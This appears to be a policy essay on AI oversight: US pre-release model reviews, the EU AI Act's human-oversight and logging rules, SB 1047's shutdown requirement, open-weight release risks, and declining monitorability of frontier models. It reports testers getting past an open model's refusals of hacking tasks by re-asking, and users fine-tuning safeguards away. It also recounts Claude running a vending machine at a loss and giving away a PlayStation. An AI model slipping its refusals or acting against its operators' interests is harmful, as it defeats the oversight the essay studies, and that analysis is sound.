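Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order for a framework that would let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. OpenAI had also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A developer is unlikely to regard a review as voluntary when the government has just forced a rival's models offline within days of their release.

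Developers also have little idea what they must do to pass. The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose information about the framework. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a working bypass would help people who want to use it. But the department could publish the kinds of weakness that lead it to withdraw a model, and who decides when a developer has fixed one, without describing any particular weakness. It does this for end-use checks, where it publishes what counts as a failed check, the names of the buyers it could not verify, and how they can get off the list.

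Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had just lost its two best products, so it had an interest in asking for this, but the demand is reasonable. Like Diem's developers, a company that does not know the objection to its model cannot fix the problem or show that the government is mistaken.

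### Why a copy is harder to inspect than a laser

End-use checks work because a physical object is in only one place at a time. If inspectors find a laser in the workshop where it belongs, they know it is not in a missile factory. If it is missing, they know something has gone wrong. Software can be copied, so finding a program on the buyer's computer doesn't tell inspectors whether there is another copy elsewhere, and a thief can take a copy without removing the original.

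Pathogens fall in between. Scientists need a laboratory to work with a virus, and inspectors can visit it, but a researcher can split one vial into two and grow more from each. The 2026 policy on pathogen research largely covers laboratory work. It does not ban purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a person or institution of concern takes part. Instead, the White House's science office is to convene a group to follow developments where biology and AI overlap.

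An AI model that runs on its developer's computers is in some ways easier to supervise than a laser. Customers send requests over the internet and never receive a copy of the model, so the developer can record what they ask and cut them off at once. Anthropic took its models offline on the day it received the order. An exporter could not do the same with equipment already abroad, nor could a developer with a model whose trained parameters it had published.

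Customers are much harder to identify. An inspector can visit a factory, but the holder of an online account may share the password or resell access to someone abroad. The June order required Anthropic to separate foreigners from Americans, and the company cut off both. Perhaps it could not tell them apart quickly enough, or could not run the models without its foreign staff. Either way, a condition based on users' nationality is of little use unless the developer can establish their nationality.

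An approver of AI systems could still borrow the two-stage timetable, with records in place of a visit. If a company doesn't hand over its agent's logs within 60 days, the approver would restrict the agent, and after another 60 days without them, it would refuse the deployment. But an agent that pays 2,000 invoices each working day would pay about 170,000 in those 120 days, so the restrictions should start before the first 60-day wait.

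## The EU AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight

The EU's *AI Act*, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, will soon require companies that sell certain AI systems in the European Union to build in activity logs and a way for people to override or stop the system. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts most of its other obligations on "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell or use only if they meet mandatory requirements. One of these is effective human oversight, which a system can fail to meet even if it has harmed no one.

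A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its intended use. Annex III lists eight areas of use, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and the courts. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore be high-risk. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the requirement probably would not apply to the invoice agent, even if people could see very little of its payments. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

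### What the Act requires of people and logs

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The provider may build some oversight measures into the system and leave others for the deployer to carry out.

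Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. They must be able to ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

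*Article 12*, on record-keeping, requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The Act sets out the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events are relevant. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. A log might show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not whether she had opened the application.

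*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so they have no duty to keep logs that the vendor holds.

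Finally, Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data about the system's performance after selling it, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider can then notice errors too rare for any single customer to spot, somewhat as the makers of natalizumab could by pooling reports from many clinics.

Together, these articles cover the four abilities that adequate supervision requires: to observe, to judge, to intervene in time and to reconstruct what happened. They resemble the British condition that a firm must be open to supervision, except that the supervisor in the British case is the regulator. Under Article 14 the supervisors will usually be the deployer's own staff, and a system could meet the requirement even if the authorities knew almost nothing about how it behaved.

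### The provider marks its own work

Under Article 43, providers of high-risk systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess their own compliance before sale, without outside approval. They follow the procedure in Annex VI, checking their quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements. A company that sells an AI recruitment agent therefore decides for itself whether recruiters can oversee the agent effectively.

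Biometrics is the exception, because a provider of a biometric system can assess itself only if it has followed official technical standards or specifications in full. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that the authorities have designated to inspect products. Makers of regulated products such as medical devices follow the inspection rules that already apply to those products. The Commission can extend outside inspection to the other seven areas, and must consider how well self-assessment is working when it does.

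Authorities mostly act after a system is on the market. Under Article 79, a national authority can investigate a system that may present a risk, order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and restrict or ban it if the company does too little. Article 82 lets the authority demand changes even to a system that complies with the Act but is still risky. A drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent judges its own compliance unless something goes wrong or an authority decides to look into it.

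Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, explains that an outside check would also be difficult because Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, and a regulator cannot see that ability directly. The regulator can see that the company appointed somebody and ran a training course, but this is weak evidence that the person would catch a mistake. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the problem, but common experience of compulsory training supports the point.

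The deployer may also be unable to see much of how the system works. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's software and compliance teams on a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs and score applicants. The firm that builds the recruitment system is legally responsible for it, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The firm then has less evidence of compliance, and the recruiters who use the system have less information for overseeing it. From December 2027, the Act will require the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs, and the authorities will be able to fine them if they don't.

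### Does the Act forbid a system that nobody can oversee?

On a plain reading, the EU AI Act bars providers from selling a high-risk system that no one can oversee effectively. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee every high-risk system, and Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their systems comply. Under Article 9, providers must also test a system before selling it to make sure that it meets the requirements, including the one on oversight. Good accuracy does not exempt a system from Article 14, which is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after a system has met the other requirements.

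The Act qualifies this requirement in several ways. Overseers need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that sorts CVs by language might need much less oversight than one that rejects applicants. Providers have to build in oversight measures only "when technically feasible". Article 9 requires them to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges. It also covers only risks that design, development or better information can reasonably reduce. A provider might therefore argue that if no known method of oversight works for its product, the law cannot require one.

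This argument is weak. The phrase about feasibility applies to measures built into the system, and a provider that cannot build them in must still identify measures the deployer can take. The basic duty in Article 14(1) has no exception for systems that are hard to oversee. Proportionality also gives the argument little support, because oversight must be proportionate to a system's autonomy as well as its risks. A more autonomous agent therefore needs more oversight, even though that oversight is harder to provide.

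The main uncertainty is the meaning of "effectively", which Article 14 does not define. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, finds the Act clear about its aims but much less clear about the specific duties of those who use AI. It is unclear, for example, whether an overseer who catches half of the serious mistakes would count as effective. No court has had to decide this because the requirement does not apply yet, and the provider will be the first to judge whether oversight of its own system is effective.

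### An agent that takes 3,000 actions an hour

Suppose a large employer uses an agent to read CVs, write to applicants, arrange interviews and send rejections, and the agent takes 3,000 actions an hour. If a recruiter needs 30 seconds to check an action, checking them all would take 25 recruiters. One recruiter can check 120 an hour, or 4%. If the agent wrongly rejects ten good applicants an hour, she will come across one of them about every two and a half hours, by which time the agent will have rejected 25 good applicants.

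She also has to recognise the mistake when she sees it. Suppose the agent invites 20% of applicants under 50 to interview, but only 17% of equally good applicants over 50. Hardly any individual rejection will look wrong, since most applicants of any age are rejected. The difference appears only in the totals, and a gap of that size would need about 1,300 applicants in each age group to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

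Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that this difficulty is built into agents. If people intervene in individual actions, they lose the autonomy that made the agent worth using. If they look only at overall patterns, they may learn of the harm after it has happened. Article 14's list of abilities shows where the trouble lies for the recruitment agent:

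| What the overseer must be able to do | How it applies to the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Know its limits and notice anomalies | Easy if it rejects everybody, hard if it is slightly unfair to one group |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Harder the longer it goes without an obvious mistake |
| Interpret its output correctly | She may have to trace a rejection through many earlier steps |
| Override or reverse its output | Possible until somebody else has the job |
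| Stop it safely | Easy, provided she knows when to |

Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Act as a whole. They argue that it assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and it is clear which company is responsible for what. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anyone checking transactions would have noticed the PlayStation, but a small discount looks normal until someone adds up the month's sales.

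EU legislators have not yet adapted Article 14 to AI agents. The law that amended the Act in July 2026 did create a code for notified bodies that want to inspect "emerging AI technologies", including "Agentic AI". This may help authorities find a qualified inspector, but it will not affect a recruitment agent whose provider assesses itself.

### Overseeing by planning ahead

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. The person in charge first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's rules, limits and values, and when it must hand a decision to a human. The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, the person examines the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda for the next round.

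Managers already supervise people this way, setting goals and limits, leaving employees to do the work, and reviewing the results. But a manager can ask employees whether they understand why a rule matters, and employees usually know a good deal about the organisation that nobody wrote down. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent lacks this background and that talking to it may not change its underlying dispositions, so the agenda has to be much more explicit.

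For the recruitment agent, the agenda might forbid it to reject anyone with the required licence, require it to pass any application that mentions a disability to the recruiter, and hold all rejections for two days. The hold would matter most because it gives the recruiter time to compare the totals for different groups and reverse the agent's decisions before any applicant hears about them. A 24-hour hold on payments would serve the same purpose for the invoice agent.

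Baum and colleagues think this kind of oversight is arguably compatible with Article 14, and the Act gives some support for that view. The provider can build in oversight measures before sale, and Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for operational constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. However, Article 14 also calls for people to monitor the system in use and override it in particular situations. An agenda alone would not satisfy that, and Baum and colleagues intend theirs to supplement intervention during use by determining when it happens.

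Like the fixed limits on a car's fuel injection, the proposal depends on listing every situation that matters. Engineers can do this for fuel injection, but an employer cannot list every way of being unfair to an applicant. The agent may also misread the agenda or fail to follow it, and the reviewer may miss this afterwards. Baum and colleagues discuss all of these failures, along with the risk that people will feel in control when they are not. A software limit that stops the agent from sending a rejection for two days is more useful than a written instruction to be careful. Automated monitors could pick out cases for the recruiter to look at, but Article 14 still requires effective oversight by people.

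### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

The requirement assumes that people are reasonably good at overseeing automated decisions. Ben Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. An agency that would otherwise hesitate to buy a flawed algorithm can feel justified in buying it if an official has the final say. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

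Some of the evidence comes from Green's own experiments. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict whether defendants would break the conditions of their pretrial release. Participants who saw an algorithm's prediction still did worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate it was. Seeing the prediction also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were members of the public, and an experienced judge might do better.

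Experience seems to help people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to just under half. These were specialists doing their own job with the scan in front of them, a much better position than most overseers will be in.

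Bauer cites another medical experiment, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because that figure is a share of the errors, it does not show whether the clinicians made more or fewer errors than they would have without AI.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the human, and to fall short when it was the AI. This is a problem for Article 14 because companies will mostly want to automate tasks at which the AI is better, and human oversight may worsen the results on those tasks.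 But the experiments measured average performance, and an overseer who slightly lowers the average could still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster.

Some evidence counts against the idea that people are especially prone to defer to machines. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The finding does not show that people are good at catching bad advice from either source.

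The evidence supports Green's first claim fairly well, at least for people who review one recommendation after another. The second claim, that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems, is plausible but harder to test, because one would have to know what the agencies would have bought without the rules.

### Testing the overseers before deployment

Green's remedy is to require a government agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the agency could not show that its overseers would catch the mistakes that matter, it could not rely on them to make the system acceptable.

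An employer could run such a test on its recruitment agent fairly cheaply, for example by planting 200 wrongful rejections among a month's real applications and counting how many its recruiters catch. If they recognise 90 of the 200 when they see them, their detection rate is 45%, give or take seven percentage points. A recruiter who sees only 4% of the agent's actions would then catch fewer than 2% of its wrongful rejections, and the employer would know it needed a different arrangement.

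The test would probably overstate how well recruiters catch mistakes, since people are more careful when they know mistakes have been planted, and real mistakes may be rarer. It would also have to be repeated when the agent or the staff changed. Even so, it could show that the recruiters' oversight was ineffective, which a certificate from a training course could not.

The Act may already require providers to test whether people can oversee a system, and not just whether it has a stop button. Article 9 obliges providers to test, before sale, that a system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Effective oversight is one of those requirements. The Commission could confirm this reading in its guidance, but providers would still choose their own thresholds, and most would still assess the results themselves.

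Bauer suggests that providers instead promise to compensate customers if the human safeguard fails. A provider whose safeguard existed only on paper could not afford to make that promise. Failures are often hard to prove, so the promised payment has to exceed the customer's loss to be convincing, but courts in many countries will not enforce such a payment in full. The payment would also protect the employer that bought the agent before it protected rejected applicants.

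### Sixteen months' delay

The rules for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The delay covers Articles 12, 14 and 26, so the Act does not yet require anyone to be able to oversee a recruitment agent.

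The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards on how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would enforce the rules. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs significantly and make it harder to introduce the rules effectively. The European Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months. The final law has fixed dates instead, so companies at least know when they have to comply, whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission's guidance on monitoring after sale is due on 2 September 2027, which will leave providers three months to use it.

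This is a reasonable argument for delaying fines. A company that must show "effective" oversight without a standard for it is in much the same position as BZX, which had to show that a bitcoin futures market was "significant" without knowing how large it had to be. The argument is less convincing for delaying everything, since a company does not need a European standard to keep logs for six months or appoint somebody who can switch the system off.

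In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities were concerned about postponing core protections while AI was changing so quickly. The delay also means that products can go on sale without those protections, so the people whose applications the systems reject bear the risk. By contrast, when American officials were late with their policy on pathogen research, the research stayed paused.

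Some effects of the delay will outlast it. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can go on selling new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private employers. A provider that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without showing that anyone can oversee it. The exemption may be less useful for agents than for other software, because providers often replace the language model inside them, and a new model could well count as a significant change. This would give providers a reason to keep the old model.

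## Open-weight models, which their developers cannot monitor after release

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting data about its performance after selling it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ability to do that. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own or rented computers and change how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself.

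### What publication gives away

In 2023 President Biden asked for a study of open-weight models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, carried it out. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), explains that developers who publish weights can no longer monitor users or revoke their access. A website can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, so there was no central copy to delete.

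Releasing a model's weights also removes many safeguards. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, ban users and fix a weakness when somebody finds one. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the screening, and can often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to carry out hacking tasks, but that AISI's testers got past this by asking again a few times.

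Other people benefit when a developer publishes a model's weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on patient records without sending them to the developer. A company can adapt the model to its own work and rely on its copy staying the same, because the developer cannot alter or withdraw it. Researchers can examine the model's internal workings, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this.

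Publication therefore moves part of the supervision from the developer to whoever runs the model:

| Ability | Developer of a closed model | Developer after publishing the weights | Company running its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sees requests and answers | Sees only what outsiders report | Sees all of its own use |
| Judge | Can compare many customers | Has test results and outside reports | Knows its own business, but no one else's |
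| Intervene | Can block users or withdraw the model | Can publish a safer version that nobody has to install | Can switch off its own copy |
| Reconstruct | Has usage records | Has none | Has whatever logs it keeps |

A company that runs its invoice agent on an open-weight model may be able to supervise it better than a customer using a vendor's hosted model could, because the company keeps the complete logs and decides when to change the model. A fraudster running the same model could supervise it in the same way, but has no wish to protect others by doing so.

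### The shutdown requirement in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, came close to making shutdown a legal requirement for models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of this.

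SB 1047's early definition of a full shutdown covered every copy on computers that the developer or a data-centre operator controlled, with a confusing exception for some licensed copies. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed simpler wording. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that developers could put the shutdown capability in the hardware instead of the model, and that the requirement would exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control, including unmodified copies. The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

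The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was not reassured, and argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...* (Li, 2024) that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might shut down. She expected universities to suffer most, because their students learn from open-weight models and cannot afford to train large ones. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied nine days later in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), which Wiener's office helped to place. He pointed out that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their control, and that this exception was there so that open-source developers could comply. Marcus made the same point in *Dear Fei-Fei*.

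The bill that the legislature passed in late August supports Bengio and Marcus's position. Li had some reason for concern, though. The committee's June wording limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final bill added the limit there too.

The exception made compliance possible, but it also removed the requirement where supervision was weakest. A developer had to be able to stop copies on its own computers, which it could probably do anyway, but not copies on anyone else's. The bill partly made up for this by requiring data-centre operators to be able to cut off customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, though running a downloaded model would take far less.

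### Responsibility for other people's changes

The ban on risky releases was a more serious problem for open-weight developers because it had no exception for copies outside their control. Developers had to consider what other people might do with the model, including after fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). They remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to a set amount of computing power.

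The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee the safety of all those copies. According to its figures, which rest partly on a leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the original training. The bill left the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to almost a third of the computing that would make a newly trained model covered.

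Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* that model builders should not be liable for harm that other people do with their models. A letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats predicted that developers would stop releasing open models in response. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that an open-source developer cannot track what people change. He thought the amendments had helped, but that compliance would still be a significant burden.

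Wiener told Fortune (2024) that this was a "light touch, basic safety bill", while a coalition letter from the R Street Institute called it "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Both descriptions could have turned out to be right. A developer could easily have published a model that was harmless even without its safeguards. But if a later model could help someone attack a power grid once its safeguards were removed, the developer would have struggled to show that the risk of publishing it was reasonable. Bengio accepted this consequence, writing that for much more advanced open models, complying would take more than prohibiting "illegal activity" in the terms of service.

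Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his veto message did not mention open weights (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, so it would burden large models doing basic tasks and might miss small ones that were just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. According to a press release from the California State Senate, it wrote AI companies' existing voluntary safety commitments into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 kept those parts of SB 1047 in some form, but dropped the full shutdown requirement, the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, and the mandatory yearly audit.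 California can therefore require a developer to explain how it manages the risks of an open release, but SB 53 does not let the state block a release on the grounds that it is irreversible.

### NTIA's test of marginal risk

NTIA published its advice in July 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government track the risks and prepare to act, and warned that banning releases immediately would cut off much of the research needed to judge them.

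NTIA wanted evidence about marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing a model adds to existing danger. Its *Background* chapter sets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also exceed the risk from other technology, such as search engines and less capable AI models. Finally, models not yet released must add to the risk from those already available.

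Suppose that of 1,000 amateurs who try to break into a small company's network, 20 succeed using a search engine and ordinary tools. With a closed model whose developer bans suspicious users, 30 succeed, and with the best open model already available, 50 do. A developer wants to publish a better model that would enable 60 to succeed. The marginal risk of publishing it is 10 in 1,000, because the other 50 could have succeeded without it.

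SB 1047 contained a narrower version of the same idea. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Marginal risk is the right measure of what a single refusal would achieve, but it can understate the combined risk of many releases. If six developers each publish a model that adds 10 successful break-ins, the total rises from 50 to 110. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it said that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to release one more. An approver could address it by comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with the previous release.

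A rule based on supervision can also conflict with a judgment based on marginal risk. An open model that is only slightly better than existing ones is as impossible to recall as a much better one, but refusing it would prevent little harm because people could keep using the older models, which nobody can recall either.

NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a restriction was needed might come only after the dangerous model was released. The danger of the drug natalizumab also became clear only after approval, but its maker could stop selling it. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug approval is reversible in practice because the regulator can take a product off the market. Whoever approves an open-weight release cannot withdraw the model afterward, and can apply what they learn only to the next one.

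NTIA's partial answer was to watch closed models, since open ones tend to reach the same abilities later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway", and wanted officials to set thresholds in advance and consider acting when a model crossed one. In its example, if a person with a specialised master's degree can use a model to make a weapon from materials sold without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. Restricting the materials would also work against people who had already downloaded a model that could not be recalled. However, NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

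### A gap of four to seven months

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed models at hacking. It found that the leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. The upper figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. Attacking one of them takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks,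 and they lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research puts the gap on hacking tasks at about 5.7 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing a gap of four to eight months in AI performance more generally.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the most out of them. But in April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open models will match those as quickly. The gap also measures only when an ability becomes available, and price affects how many people use it. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

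Four to seven months is very little time for a government to act. NTIA's report came out nine months after President Biden asked for it, and American officials took 441 days to write their policy on pathogen research. Companies can do more in that time, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before comparable open models arrive. AISI recommends this kind of preparation, which does not require anyone to supervise the attackers.

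The gap also limits what one developer can achieve by holding back. If it keeps its best model closed and a competitor publishes an equally capable one six months later, the refusal has delayed the danger by six months. The delay may be well worth having, but it is much less than preventing the danger.

### What governments now allow

The American government has moved towards encouraging open weights. President Trump revoked the order that led to NTIA's report in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July called for federal support for open-weight models. The voluntary framework for examining models before release does not forbid publishing weights. The government had Anthropic's closed models taken offline after release, but it could not do that with an open-weight model, so examining one before release would be especially valuable.

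The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, and track and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. If the weights are open, the provider will depend on other people to tell it about incidents. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider of an open-weight model could stop only its own distribution.

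China's government has promoted open-source AI, including in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, and Chinese companies made both of the open models in AISI's 2026 comparison. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer services to the public in China. They give regulators some control over a Chinese company that runs an open model as a service for the public, but none over a person in another country who has downloaded the model.

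None of the three makes the ability to recall a model a condition of publishing its weights.

### Would a strict rule end open releases?

A rule against every deployment that the developer could not monitor and recall would end all open-weight releases, from frontier models to ones that run on a phone. Even a hospital that closely supervised its use of a published model would lose the model, because the developer could not see what the hospital was doing.

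An approver can judge each use of a closed model separately, approving a hospital but refusing a fraudster. Once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can run the model without approval. Publication is therefore the last step an approver can refuse, and the decision has to account for everyone who might download the weights.

The rule does not have to be so strict, because it requires only adequate supervision. If a model could do little harm in anybody's hands, nobody needs to be able to recall it. A capability threshold therefore follows from the rule. Developers could freely publish the weights of models below the threshold, but they would have to keep the weights of models above it closed unless they could show that some other form of supervision was adequate.

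Choosing what to measure is difficult, because computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. NTIA notes that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the previous generation's 70-billion-parameter version on several tests. The clearest harm from open models so far also comes from small ones. Bengio cites an open model that people use to make child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter points out that the models behind such images are far below the size at which the government would count them as "dual-use foundation models", so a threshold for frontier models would not have covered them.

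Testing what a model can do is better, provided that the testers first remove its safeguards and fine-tune it, as a determined user would. Even then, people may find ways to get more capability from a model years after its release. The capability threshold for publishing a model should therefore be below the level at which it becomes dangerous. Testing cannot determine exactly how large this margin should be, but the developer of a closed model can use a smaller one because it can still withdraw the model.

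A threshold would still end open releases of the best models if they exceeded it. They probably would exceed a threshold for hacking ability, if AISI's warnings are right. NTIA lists possible drawbacks, including slower safety research and the loss of talent and investment to countries with looser rules. Some commenters also told NTIA that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as free speech. If other countries kept publishing equally capable models, Americans would face these drawbacks and much of the risk would remain.

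Staged release would reduce the cost. The developer first offers the model as a closed service, perhaps sharing the weights with a few vetted researchers, and publishes the weights later if no serious problem appears. Suppose that publishing the weights is worth $10 million a month more to users than keeping the model closed, that a dangerous model would do $3 billion of damage if published, and that six months of closed use would reveal the danger 60% of the time. The delay costs $60 million and, if the model is dangerous, saves $1.8 billion on average. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 60 ÷ 1,800, or about 3.3%.

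Keeping the model closed for six months would reveal less about what people might do by fine-tuning its weights, so the 60% figure may be optimistic. The wait would also badly hurt the developer's competitive position. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so a competitor could well release one as good by the time the six months were up.

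## Frontier models that are becoming harder to monitor

The developer of a closed model can record what the model does and take it offline, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do once people have downloaded it. But records help only if somebody can tell from them whether the model is behaving as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can judge this from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence. In 2026, AISI and several developers found that monitorability was falling in the most capable models. An approver who refuses deployments that cannot be supervised would have to decide how far monitorability can fall before supervision becomes inadequate.

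### What a monitor can look at

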